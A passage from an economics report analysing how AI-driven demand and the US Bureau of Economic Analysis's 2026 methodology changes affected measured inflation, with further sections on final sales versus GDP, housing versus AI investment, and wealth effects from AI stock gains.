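Whichever treatment is right in principle, the old one was awkward for a central bank because it fed stock market movements directly into consumer inflation. AI companies make up so much of the US stock market that optimism about AI could raise core inflation even if no investment manager had changed a fee schedule and no household had less to spend. Even with shop prices unchanged, a 20% fall in portfolios would have taken about a third of a percentage point off core inflation.

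Portfolio-management fees had a larger effect than software. They rose 21.6% over the year to May 2026 and added 0.37 points to core PCE inflation, according to Bloomberg Economics calculations reported in *降通胀靠统计局？* (杨, 2026). The fees were one of the main reasons core PCE inflation was running unusually far above core CPI inflation. Employ America's commentary on the May figures (2026) lists portfolio management among the services whose prices were rising fast, along with health care, air fares, restaurants and hotels, so fast price rises were not confined to badly measured categories.

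The rise in share prices had causes besides AI, so the AI boom accounts for only part of the 0.37 points. The software figure has the same limitation, since companies also raise subscription prices for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The methods in force since September 2026

BEA announced new methods for both categories, and for legal services, on 24 June 2026. It introduced them in its annual update on 30 September.

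BEA now estimates growth in the volume of portfolio management services from growth in the industry's total hours worked, which is employment multiplied by average hours. It counts the rest of the growth in spending as a change in price. Bloomberg Economics calculates that this method lowers the measured fee increase for the year to May from 21.6% to 14.3%, and its contribution to core inflation from 0.37 to 0.24 percentage points.

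For the same dollars spent, a smaller price increase means a larger volume. Real spending on portfolio management fell by 1.6% over the year to May under the old method, but 杨 reports that it would have risen by 4.8% under the new one. Bloomberg Economics expected the change in method to add 0.02 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025 and 0.09 points to the annualized rate for the first quarter of 2026. The old method therefore made inflation look too high and growth too low, and these errors have opposite effects on the interest rate prescribed by a rule such as Taylor's.

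BEA can't apply the full method immediately each month. Goldman Sachs economists quoted by Reuters expect the first two estimates to follow average hourly earnings. Later estimates will use spending and hours. When share prices move sharply, the first estimates will probably miss much of the change in fees, so the revisions could be large.

Measuring volume by hours can make higher productivity look like inflation, and AI could make this error worse. Suppose AI tools allow investment firms to serve the same customers, for the same fees, in 20% fewer hours. The new method would show a 20% fall in volume and a 25% rise in price (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), although the customers had noticed no difference. The old method could also show false inflation in this category, but because of share prices.

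For software, BEA combined the CPI index it had been using with two producer price indexes, one for game publishing and one for hosting and related computing services. Wells Fargo's economists, in FXStreet's *New inflation methodology, same-ish result*, calculated that a simple average of the three would cut the category's inflation over the year to May from 14.5% to 6.8%. The two added indexes must have risen by about 3% on average. Because the category has a weight of 1.2%, the change would take slightly less than 0.1 percentage points off core inflation.

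The combination deals best with the missing hosting services, which now have their own price index. Flash drives remain in the CPI component but count for less. BEA made no adjustment for AI features, and its description of the method doesn't mention subscription pricing. Games now directly influence the combined measure.

BEA changed its source of prices for legal services for reasons unrelated to AI. BLS had mostly stopped publishing its consumer price index for legal services in 2023, and the last published value was for September 2024. BEA then used unpublished values, which fell short of BLS's quality standards and had started to move erratically. From 2024 onwards, the revised series uses producer prices for legal services that households buy. Those prices had been rising faster than the old series, so Wells Fargo expected the change to raise measured inflation slightly.

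### What the revision did to core inflation

Most forecasters expected the three changes together to lower core inflation for the year to May by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points from the 3.4% that BEA had first reported.

| Forecaster | Expected effect on core PCE inflation for May |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 3.4% becomes 3.2% |
| JPMorgan | 3.4% becomes 3.3%, after rounding |
| Wells Fargo | about 0.2 points lower |
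| TD Securities | about 0.15 points lower |

The Bloomberg and Wells Fargo calculations add up to a similar total. Portfolio management subtracts 0.13 points, software subtracts almost 0.1, and legal services add a little back.

Core inflation was 3.3% for the year to July in BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index, Excluding Food and Energy* (2026), released on 26 August, and 3.0% for the year to August in the release of 30 September. The August release was the last before the update, so the July figure came from the old methods and the August figure from the new ones. Core prices rose by 0.2% in both July and August, so most of the apparent drop in the annual rate probably came from the revision. News reports compared the two annual figures directly, and Rogers (2026), in *PCE inflation gauge cools, but further rate hikes from Fed loom*, described inflation as cooling.

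The forecasts that Rogers quotes allow a rough estimate of the size of the revisions. Economists had expected core prices to rise by 0.3% in August and 3.3% over the year, but they rose by 0.2% and 3.0%. The lower monthly figure explains 0.1 points of the 0.3-point surprise in the annual rate, which leaves about 0.2 points for revisions to earlier months. Annual overall PCE inflation was 3.4% instead of the expected 3.7%, although the monthly figure matched the forecast, which suggests a revision of about 0.3 points. Because all these numbers are rounded, each estimate could easily be off by 0.1 points.

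The result is close to what the banks had predicted, perhaps slightly larger. It can't be attributed entirely to the three new methods, because the annual update added other new data the same day. The upward revision of second-quarter GDP growth, which BEA published that morning, also came partly from higher consumer spending. Based on Bloomberg's figures, the new treatment of portfolio fees can explain only a small part of the revision.

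Under the new methods, core inflation has since gone back up. It was 3.1% in September, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, September 2026* (2026), released on 29 October, and 3.3% in October, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), released on 25 November. On a consistent basis, it has probably risen by about 0.2 points since July, but an analyst who compares October's 3.3% with the 3.3% first published for July will conclude that it hasn't changed.

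### Appearances and interest rates

Axios considers the changes entirely defensible on technical grounds but badly timed. Inflation had been above the Fed's target for five years, President Trump was demanding rate cuts, and less than a year earlier he had fired the head of BLS after a weak jobs report. Fisher Investments notes that some people found lower inflation figures suspiciously convenient for Warsh, the new Fed chair, though it thinks their suspicions are misplaced. BEA had also switched some of its source data earlier, outside the usual annual update and without announcing it.

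The details of the September changes make manipulation unlikely. BEA published its plans three months in advance and also applied the new methods to past years. One of the three changes raises current inflation, and Wells Fargo found that in some periods, such as early 2024, the new methods would have shown core inflation 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than the old ones. Someone who wanted permanently lower figures would have chosen other methods. BEA could still have timed a real correction for a convenient moment, but the faults in the software index had become obvious only a few months before.

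Criticism of BEA's transparency is better founded. FXStreet reports that BEA won't publish the weights in its combined price indexes and that outsiders can no longer find the price of portfolio management in the monthly producer price report. This makes the PCE index harder to predict and check. Vikas Patel of Employ America asked BEA to be more open about timing, weights and revisions, and to examine other categories with similar problems. Tax services may be one of them. Employ America says BEA had recently reduced the CPI's role in that category and filled the gap with a trend based on its own judgement.

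Bank economists expected the revision to have little effect on interest rates. Eli Nir and Oscar Munoz of TD Securities, in FXStreet's *United States* (2026), saw virtually no implications for the Fed because the three categories make up only 3.67% of the PCE basket. A small basket share is a weak argument by itself, because software and portfolio fees together had added about half a percentage point to core inflation over the year to May. Wells Fargo argued more convincingly that inflation would still be about a full point above target after the revision.

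Investors responded a little to the revised figures, which came out after the Fed had raised its target range to 3.75–4% earlier in September. Rogers reports that on the morning of the release, the probability of another increase in October implied by futures prices fell from 44.8% to 34.9%, even though the stronger GDP figure released at the same time should have raised it. But the implied probability that rates would be higher by the end of the year barely changed from almost 90%.

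Fed officials can limit the effect of mismeasured prices without relying on BEA to correct each category. The Dallas Fed (2026) publishes a trimmed mean, which leaves out the largest price increases and decreases each month and averages the rest. In April 2026 it showed 12-month inflation of 2.3%, compared with 3.3% for core PCE. The one-point gap is several times the size of the September revision, but it is not an estimate of measurement error, because a trimmed mean also discards genuine extreme price changes, such as the 69% jump in the price of flash drives.

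## The price rises that AI demand does cause

BEA's September corrections lowered measured core PCE inflation by about 0.2 percentage points, but they didn't lower the prices people pay for laptops. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports that Apple raised MacBook and iPad prices by 17–25% in June 2026 and blamed surging demand for memory and storage. A customer who pays 20% more for the same machine faces a true price increase, regardless of how the index measures it.

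AI demand affects consumer prices mainly through electronics, software subscriptions and electricity. The table uses the October 2026 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026), published on 10 November. It gives monthly changes because most 12-month rates don't exist, as the government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting prices in October 2025.

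| US consumer prices, 2026 | Weight in CPI | August | September | October | Three months together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related devices | 0.32% | +3.8% | +1.4% | +0.5% | +5.8% |
| Smartphones | below 0.40% | −1.7% | +0.4% | +1.4% | +0.1% |
| Software and accessories | 0.03% | −2.2% | +0.4% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Electricity | 2.51% | −0.2% | +0.2% | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| All items except food and energy | 78.9% | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.9% |

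Only computers clearly outpaced core prices over these three months.

### Memory chips in computers and phones

As data centres bought up memory, the Amazon price of a popular 32-gigabyte memory kit rose from about $110 to $415 in a year, according to Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI*. If the maker of a $1,500 computer paid $305 more for memory and passed on the full increase, the computer would cost 20% more. Large manufacturers probably pay less than Amazon's customers, but Apple's price increases are in that range.

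The higher costs took roughly half a year to show up in the CPI. In January 2026, the prices that US manufacturers received for storage devices rose a record 8.8% in a month. Yet the consumer price index for computers, in FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026), was 0.4% higher in March than in September 2025. The index's big jump came in August, two months after Apple's announcement. Manufacturers can delay raising prices by using up chips they bought at the old price and by accepting lower profits for a while.

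Computers cost at least 7% more in October 2026 than in September 2025. This figure comes from adding up the monthly changes, using FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers* (2026) for April and May. More increases may follow. US import prices for computers and semiconductors rose by 26.5% over the year to October, according to a social media post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Imported Computer and Chip Prices Up a Record 26.5% in October* (2026). However, the import figure includes servers and chips that households don't buy.

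Smartphone prices rose 1.4% in October, the largest rise ever in the official index, but this only made up for a fall in August. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) notes that Apple also launched the iPhone Duo in October. The figure may therefore partly depend on how BLS adjusted for the new model.

### Software subscriptions

The link between data centres and software prices is looser. In January 2025, Microsoft raised the price of its personal Microsoft 365 subscription for the first time. Adobe raised the price of a photography plan by 50% soon afterwards, and Intuit charged 45% more for its accounting software QuickBooks from August 2025 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman*). All three added AI features that cost money to run. But the companies may also have used the new features as an opportunity to charge more, and outsiders cannot tell how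 much of each increase was needed to cover costs.

The lag varies by customer. Someone with a monthly plan pays the new price almost at once, while someone with an annual plan may not pay it until renewal. Price rises for business subscriptions take even longer to affect households. Microsoft's 365 E3 plan for companies went from $36 to $39 in July 2026, and consumers will pay for that only if those companies raise their own prices.

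The CPI for software and accessories rose by 21% in the first half of 2026 and then fell by 3.3% between July and October. Companies rarely cut subscription fees, so discounts or cheaper accessories probably explain the fall. Like the faults in the index, the fall is a reason not to read the first-half surge as a lasting trend in subscription prices.

### Electricity bills

US electricity production barely grew for more than a decade, then rose 2.5% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Data centres use about 6% of the country's power, and Goldman Sachs expects that share to reach about 11% by the end of the decade. Household electricity prices were 4.6% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*. They rose another 2.7% between March and October, about the same annual pace.

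Because electricity makes up 2.5% of the CPI, a 4.6% increase in its price adds about 0.12 percentage points to overall inflation. But consumer prices rose by 3.3% over the year to March, so electricity became only 1.3% more expensive relative to everything else. That relative increase adds about 0.03 points, and data centres caused only part of it, since fuel costs and grid repairs also affect bills.

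The lag is longest for electricity, because state regulators approve most household tariffs and utilities recover the cost of new power stations over many years. Goldman Sachs expects electricity to add 0.1–0.2 percentage points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years. Core inflation excludes household electricity but includes services that businesses use electricity to provide. Abecasis and Wei (2026) of Goldman Sachs name medical care, restaurants and transport as the main services through which power costs reach core PCE prices. The link to AI is not obvious from the prices of these services.

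### How Goldman Sachs's estimates work

On 4 May 2026 Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation over the previous year and 0.1 points to core CPI inflation. He expected the same again over the next 12 months. An estimate of this kind adds up the effects on particular prices:

contribution = weight in the index × (actual price change − price change without AI)

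Nobody can observe the price change without AI, so the result depends on the economist's judgement about it.

Published weights roughly reproduce Abecasis's estimates of 0.3 points for core PCE inflation and 0.1 points for core CPI inflation. Computers, phones and software together make up about 1% of core CPI. Goldman's equity analysts expected computers and non-Apple smartphones to become about 10% more expensive in 2026, and a 10% rise across that 1% would add 0.1 points. Software has a weight of 1.2% in core PCE, and its price rose by 14.5% over the year to May under BEA's old method, which adds 0.17 points. The same rise adds less than 0.01 points to core CPI inflation. Software's weight can therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the two estimates, though Abecasis may have calculated them differently.

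Estimates of AI's effect on prices depend heavily on what would have happened without AI. Software used to get about 5% cheaper every year. Assuming this would have continued without AI, AI's contribution through software is 0.23 points instead of 0.17. The choice of price index also matters, because BEA's new method puts the increase in software prices at 6.8%, which would lower Abecasis's total from 0.3 to about 0.2 points.

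PIMCO, an asset manager, gives AI a much larger role. Core PCE inflation usually runs 0.3–0.4 percentage points below core CPI inflation, but by spring 2026 it was 0.6 points above. PIMCO attributes the recent widening largely to AI. Abecasis's estimates account for 0.2 points of the total shift, which was almost a full point. PIMCO's claim is more plausible if PIMCO also counts the rise in portfolio-management fees as an effect of AI.

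In July Megan Peters, also of Goldman Sachs, estimated the effect on US core PCE inflation at about 0.2 percentage points, rising to a peak of 0.5 by the end of the year. She estimated an average effect of about 0.1 points for Canada, Australia, Europe, Britain and Japan. One reason for the difference is that software and accessories make up about 1% of the US index but less than 0.5% of the index in other developed economies.

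The weights can explain only part of the difference. The US peak seems to be based on an assumption that software and accessories would cost 30% more in November than a year earlier, which contributes 0.3 of the 0.5 points. Halving the weight would reduce the total to about 0.35, still well above 0.1, so measured prices must also be rising less in the other countries. Memory chips trade on a world market and the big software companies sell everywhere, so part of the difference may come from the way US statisticians measure software prices.

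Her forecast of the peak now looks too high. US software prices have fallen since July instead of climbing towards 30%, and BEA's new method gives the old index less influence.

Outside the developed economies, AI demand has had a clear effect on electronics prices in India. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Driven Chip Shortage Pushes Up Consumer Electronics Prices in India* (2026) reports that inflation in information and communication equipment rose from 4.94% in September to 7.75% in October, and that the finance ministry blamed the AI-driven chip shortage.

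All of Goldman's figures are one bank's estimates and forecasts, and the official evidence is narrower. The Federal Reserve's software note (2026) covers only one category. According to the minutes of the Fed's June meeting, the staff raised their inflation forecast for the year partly because of the AI buildout's effect on consumer prices. That supports the direction of Goldman's estimates but not their size.

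### Relative prices and general inflation

When memory gets more expensive and total spending stays the same, households have less money left for other things, so other prices tend to rise more slowly. The jump in memory prices raises annual inflation for 12 months and then drops out of the figure. Higher interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so a central bank that raised rates in response would reduce spending after the problem had passed. Central banks therefore often "look through" such a change in relative prices, leaving rates alone.

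The memory shortage fits this case imperfectly. In the textbook example, supply falls, as when a war cuts off oil. Here, though, chipmakers are producing more than before, and prices have risen because AI companies are buying so much. Central banks raise rates to restrain this kind of heavy spending. Memory could be the first market where general excess demand becomes visible, because its supply responds so slowly.

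Most memory chip factories are in Asia, so high memory chip prices are weak evidence that American workers and factories are fully occupied. American construction wages are better evidence. In spring 2026 they were 4.3% higher than a year earlier, compared with 3.5% for all workers, and demand for data centres was one cause.

A central bank can find even a true one-off price rise hard to ignore if it follows several others. In a midyear discussion of the US economy, economists at Goldman Sachs said that a central bank would normally look through tariffs, an oil spike or a faulty price index. But they thought the Fed might have little patience left, because it had played down different causes of high inflation for too long and people could get used to high inflation.

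The most direct way to tell a change in relative prices from general inflation is to look at how widely prices are rising. If AI were only making a few things more expensive, other prices would be rising at a normal pace. But core consumer prices rose by 0.3% in each of the three months to October, an annual rate of 3.7%, with increases in medical care, car insurance, recreation, education and furniture. Based on the effects listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), computers, phones, software and electricity together caused only about 7% of October's rise in the whole index. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, called inflation "broad, persistent, a little bit everywhere" in an interview for Rugaber's *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026).

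Wage growth suggested less inflationary pressure, at least in the spring. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year, wage growth of 3.5% raises labour costs per unit of output by 2%, in line with the Fed's inflation target. Faster wage growth across many industries would be a sign of excess demand, whereas a pay premium for construction workers alone is another change in relative prices.

A jump in a few prices should raise core inflation but hardly affect a trimmed mean, which drops extreme changes. In May 2026, core PCE inflation was 3.4% and the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean was 2.35%. Median PCE inflation, the rate for the middle category when categories are ranked by price change, was 2.83%. Large increases in a few categories explained much of core inflation's excess over 2%, but the median suggests that the typical price was also rising too fast. Employ America thinks the trimmed mean and the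 median understate underlying inflation. Its own trimmed measure, which leaves out housing and prices that statisticians have to impute, was accelerating. All these readings predate the autumn, when core inflation rose again.

Firms that expect high inflation raise their prices sooner, and their workers ask for more pay. Hoenig warns that conspicuous increases, such as those for iPads and Xbox consoles, could make inflation expectations harder to control. Policymakers disagreed about this danger in November. Some still regarded tariffs and supply shocks as temporary, while others feared that the effects were spreading and could become embedded, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

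By late 2026 the evidence suggested that inflation was general and that AI-affected prices contributed only a little to it directly. Core PCE inflation was 3.3% in October, 1.3 points above the target. Even Abecasis's estimate of 0.3 points would explain less than a quarter of the excess, so inflation would still be too high if the Fed ignored every AI-related price. However, his estimate leaves out any inflation that AI causes by raising spending across the economy, through investment and share prices.

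### Why prices may go up and then down

Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise inflation first and lower it later. The upward pressure on prices could ease in two ways, only one of which requires AI to make the economy more productive.

Once memory prices stop rising, their contribution to inflation disappears within a year, even if they stay high. If new factories then bring prices down, the contribution becomes negative.

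A lasting reduction in inflation depends on productivity. Growth in labour costs per unit of output roughly equals wage growth minus productivity growth. If wages grow by 3.5% and productivity by 1.5%, these costs rise by about 2%. If AI raised productivity growth to 2.5%, they would rise by only about 1%, and competition would push firms to pass on some of the saving. The effect would fade if workers then won raises of 4.5%. Goldman expects wages to catch up eventually, so it considers the fall in inflation temporary too. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management thinks AI will also weaken workers' bargaining power and make it easier for buyers to compare prices, which would hold inflation down for longer.

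The main objection is that these gains had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. As of March 2026, Goldman had found no meaningful relationship between AI and economy-wide productivity, although companies that measured specific tasks reported gains of around 30%. Kelly thought in the spring that most companies had probably not yet saved much money with the newest models, and were even less likely to have passed savings on to customers. AI has improved quickly since then, but better models lower consumer prices only after firms reorganise their work around the models and competition forces firms to share the savings.

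Past technologies are a limited guide to how AI will affect prices. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale told Axios that the Industrial Revolution led to falling prices in the 1870s, but warned against being too certain about AI. The internet's effect on prices is hard to isolate because global trade was expanding at the same time.

A St. Louis Fed working paper from March 2026, quoted by Lichtenberg, warns that if the Fed cuts interest rates in anticipation of AI's productivity gains and the gains arrive late, inflation could stay above target even after they arrive. A fall in electronics prices would be poor evidence that the gains had arrived, because a glut of memory chips would also lower those prices.

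## Reading domestic demand when one sector drives it

If AI raises inflation by increasing total spending, a central bank needs to know how fast spending is growing and who is spending. To judge this, many forecasters use final sales to private domestic purchasers instead of GDP. This measure adds household consumption to private fixed investment and leaves out trade, inventories and government spending. On 25 November 2026, BEA estimated that these sales grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, compared with 4.3% for GDP. But the 5.8% includes imported servers, which put no pressure on American workers or factories, and it averages a boom in computing equipment with a slump in housing.

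### Why forecasters prefer it to GDP

Trade and inventories swing from quarter to quarter for reasons that have little to do with where the economy is heading. When companies hurry to import goods before a tariff takes effect, or run down their stocks, GDP growth can move by a percentage point or more while households and firms keep buying much as before. Jason Furman popularised the narrower measure, which leaves out both, as "core GDP". The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July record the staff's view that it often gives a better signal of momentum than GDP.

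The measure has been steadier than GDP only in recent years. Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *On MarketPlace* that from 2000 to 2019 its growth rate varied slightly more than GDP's, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points against 2.3. From 2022 to early 2026 it varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points against 1.7 for GDP. He also found that the previous quarter's level of final sales explained GDP growth better than the previous quarter's level of GDP did, with errors about a fifth smaller. This is weak evidence that final sales can forecast GDP, because it covers only 17 quarters and both of his equations also use sales growth from the quarter being explained, which a forecaster wouldn't have yet.

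Estimates of final sales also get revised. BEA first estimated that final sales grew 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026, then lowered the figure to 2.4% and, in June, two months after the first estimate, to 1.7%. The June release revised GDP growth in the opposite direction, from 1.6% to 2.1%.

### Imported servers count in full

Final sales measure what buyers spend, wherever the goods come from. Suppose American companies buy $10 billion more imported servers this quarter than last. Final sales are roughly $7 trillion a quarter, so they grow by an extra 0.14%, or almost 0.6 percentage points at an annual rate. GDP doesn't change, because the extra imports cancel the extra investment.

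Domestic demand has always included spending on imported cars and phones. This does little harm as long as imports make up a steady share of what people buy, because spending and domestic production then grow at similar rates. The AI boom has made it a problem by quickly raising the imported share of investment.

The two measures diverged in the second quarter of 2026. In late July the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model, which estimates GDP from monthly data before the official release, put GDP growth at 1.4% and growth in final sales at 2.9%. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* attributes the gap to net exports, which took 1.3 percentage points off GDP growth as AI-related imports outpaced a large rise in oil exports. The arithmetic supports this. Final sales are about 86% of GDP, so their 2.9% growth adds about 2.5 points to GDP growth. Subtracting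 1.3 for trade leaves 1.2, and inventories and government account for the remaining 0.2.

Later estimates widened the gap. BEA's first official figures, released on 30 July, showed sales growing a full percentage point faster than the model had estimated. On 26 August, BEA (2026) raised its estimate of sales growth again and left its estimate of GDP growth unchanged. By the 29 October release, it had raised both.

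| Second quarter of 2026, annual rates | GDP | Final sales to private domestic purchasers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July (Atlanta Fed model) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 30 July | 1.5% | 3.9% | 2.4 |
| 26 August | 1.5% | 4.2% | 2.7 |
| 29 October | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.4 |

Officials looking at the data in August saw GDP growing more slowly than the economy's long-run pace of about 2%, but final sales growing at twice that pace.

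The gap between the two measures is not a reliable gauge of AI imports, because inventories and government spending also affect it. In the first estimate for the third quarter, trade subtracted 3.3 points from GDP growth, compared with 1.3 points in the July estimate for the second. Yet the gap narrowed to 1.5 points, because inventories added 1.6 points to GDP growth and government spending also rose. On 25 November the Atlanta Fed's model put fourth-quarter growth in both measures at 2.9% (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*), which would leave no gap even if companies were still importing servers.

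### Which measure answers which question

Final sales to private domestic purchasers are the better guide to how willing households and companies are to spend and whether higher interest rates have started to discourage them. GDP is the better starting point for judging pressure on domestic workers and factories, because it excludes imports and includes the exports and government services that Americans produce. A car made in Michigan for a Canadian buyer, for example, uses American labour but does not count towards final sales.

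Labour data from the summer fit the GDP reading better. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had hardly moved in two years. Average hourly earnings had risen by 3.5% over the year, 0.4 percentage points less than a year earlier. If spending had grown by more than 4% and the increase had gone mainly to American producers, wages would probably have risen faster. By one measure, the labour market looked somewhat tighter by October, when new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest since 1969 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*). However, a low number of claims shows only that employers are laying off few people, and many employers were also hiring few.

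Errors in prices affect both measures. The revised software prices that raised third-quarter GDP growth also explain part of the rise in estimated sales growth from 4.9% to 5.8%. IANS reported that consumer software was among the goods that raised the estimate of household spending. Some of the apparent surge in demand therefore came from a change in the estimated price of what companies had already bought.

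### What lies beneath the total

| Third quarter of 2026, annual rates | Estimate of 29 October | Estimate of 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Final sales to private domestic purchasers | +4.9% | +5.8% |
| Consumer spending | +3.8% | +4.2% |
| Business investment | +12.7% | +16.1% |
| – of which all equipment | +20.9% | +21.8% |
| – of which information processing equipment | +37.4% | |
| – of which software | +9.6% | |
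| Housing investment | −3.3% | |

The October details come from *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Most of the November details come from *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), which reports that housing was still a drag but gives no new figure for it.

AI accounts for most of the growth in investment, but consumer spending still contributes the most to growth in final sales. It makes up almost four-fifths of final sales, so its 3.8% growth added about 3 percentage points to the 4.9% total. Information processing equipment and software, at roughly 2% of GDP each, together added a little over 1 point. Without those two categories, final sales would have grown at about 4%.

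Business investment outside AI has been much weaker. Total fixed investment would have shrunk in the fourth quarter of 2025 without the AI boom, according to an analysis by TD Securities in FXStreet. Spending on business structures, which include offices, shops, factories and data centres, fell in all five quarters from spring 2025 to spring 2026. BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* (2026), as of 30 July, shows that this took 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points off fixed investment growth each quarter. If data centre construction was rising then, spending on other structures must have fallen faster than the total.

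The fall in structures seems to have ended in the third quarter. 牛 attributes 1.8 points of the growth in business investment to them. The contributions in that report add up to almost a point less than the total, so the exact number is doubtful, but subtracting equipment and intellectual property from the total also leaves a positive amount for structures. Housing has not recovered. By late October it had shrunk in six of the previous seven quarters, and Goldman Sachs expected it to fall at a rate of 5.0% in the fourth quarter while business investment grew by 8.2%.

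### Why interest rates affect housing more than servers

Most people buy a house with borrowed money and repay it over decades, so the interest rate largely determines whether they can afford it. In October 2026 the average rate on a 30-year mortgage was 7.32%. At that rate, a $400,000 loan costs about $2,750 a month, compared with about $2,480 at 6.32%. The extra percentage point raises the monthly payment by 11%, and some buyers no longer qualify.

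Interest is a minor cost for the owner of an AI server. The rack in the example by Carpinelli and colleagues costs $4.5 million to install and rents for at least $6.6 million a year. If the owner borrows the full price, one extra percentage point of interest costs $45,000 a year, or 0.7% of the rent. If competition cut the rent to $1.5 million, the share would rise to 3%. The owner has to recover the price within a few years, before the chips become obsolete, so the expected rent and the speed of obsolescence matter far more than the cost of the loan. Many companies also fear falling behind their rivals and commit to orders long before delivery.

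These are reasons to expect a weak response, but the boom has been too short for anyone to measure the response reliably. It may also be getting stronger. The largest AI companies used to pay for data centres mainly out of profits, but their investment has outgrown their spare cash. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and that private credit funds and similar lenders had another $200 billion in loans outstanding to AI-related companies. Lenders can refuse a firm that has to borrow, or charge it much more interest. By July 2026, investors were already asking for a larger premium on the bonds of the biggest data centre operators, relative to other highly rated companies.

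A central bank has only one policy rate, and it affects some kinds of spending more than others. In an invented economy, private spending is 100, made up of 5 for AI investment, 5 for housing and 90 for everything else. A rate increase lowers housing by 8% and other spending by 0.5%, and leaves AI investment unchanged. Total spending falls by 0.85, and housing accounts for nearly half of that (0.4), although it is only a twentieth of private spending. James Hamilton expects something similar in the United States, writing in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that housing "will bear the brunt of any Fed tightening".

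The total's 5.8% growth therefore describes both sectors poorly. AI investment is growing many times faster and may hardly slow when rates rise, while housing is already shrinking and would shrink further. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management sees "a silver lining" for financial markets, since weak housing offsets some of the growth and inflation that AI causes. But he also notes that mortgage rates averaged 7.68% over the past 50 years, so 7.32% isn't unusual. High house prices relative to incomes probably explain part of the slump as well.

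### Is AI crowding out other investment?

Crowding out is when heavy spending by one sector makes others spend less, by raising interest rates or bidding up wages and the price of materials. Rainey writes that investment in data centres crowded out home building in the third quarter, but offers no evidence. A difference in growth rates between two sectors doesn't show that one is holding back the other.

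There is better evidence that AI companies compete with other builders for the same workers. Several Fed officials said in July that the AI buildout had created strong demand for electricians, machinists and engineers and had notably raised their pay. Some also mentioned large price increases for the chips and steel that go into data centres. A housebuilder who needs an electrician or steel has to pay the higher wages and prices too. Large companies could also borrow easily in the summer, whereas many households and small businesses found credit somewhat tight. This is weaker evidence of competition for credit, because lenders may simply have worried about whether the smaller borrowers would repay.

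The long fall in business investment outside technology, which Knightley documented, may also be a result of crowding out, but other explanations fit just as well. Factory construction had boomed after 2022 on federal subsidies for chip plants and was likely to fall back anyway. Inflation from tariffs and oil has kept interest rates up independently of AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that business investment hasn't crowded out housing or public projects. They compare countries using an index of AI preparedness, which covers things like digital infrastructure and skills. Since late 2023, business investment has grown faster in the better-prepared countries. They base their conclusion on total investment, which is also higher as a share of GDP in those countries.

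That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Better-prepared countries may have been investing more for years for reasons unrelated to AI. Their total investment could also be higher even if housing investment fell, as long as data-centre investment rose by more. The difference in total investment appears mainly among the countries that invest least. And if American AI spending raises interest rates worldwide, it will discourage housing investment in both groups, so comparing them cannot reveal the effect.

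Imports are a stronger reason to think the AI boom is not crowding out other investment. An American company that buys a Taiwanese server does not compete with American housebuilders for workers or factory space. Foreigners also finance part of the boom by buying US assets, which limits the rise in interest rates. Investment in industrial equipment grew at a rate of 24.7% in the third quarter, a further sign that other firms can still invest, though the category includes turbines and transformers, some of which supply data centres.

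AI investment is probably crowding out some construction by competing for skilled tradespeople, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the weakness in housing. Any effect through interest rates depends largely on how much the Fed is responding to AI when it sets them.

### Spending out of share-price gains

AI also affects household consumption, the largest part of final sales, by making shareholders richer. The S&P 500 index of large US companies rose by about 80% from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, AI firms' share of the US stock market's value rose from 24% to 40%. If the whole market also grew by 80%, from 100 to 180, AI firms grew from 24 to 72 and accounted for 48 of the 80 points gained, or 60%. AI itself explains less of the gain than that, because some of these firms also earn a lot from advertising, retail or ordinary software.

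Economists call the extra spending from such gains the wealth effect. Chinn cites an estimate that wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in US consumption in 2025. The estimate comes from *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), a short paper from the French central bank.

They use an error correction model, which combines quick reactions with a slow pull towards a long-run level:

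consumption growth = short-run effects + s × (long-run level − actual level in the previous quarter)

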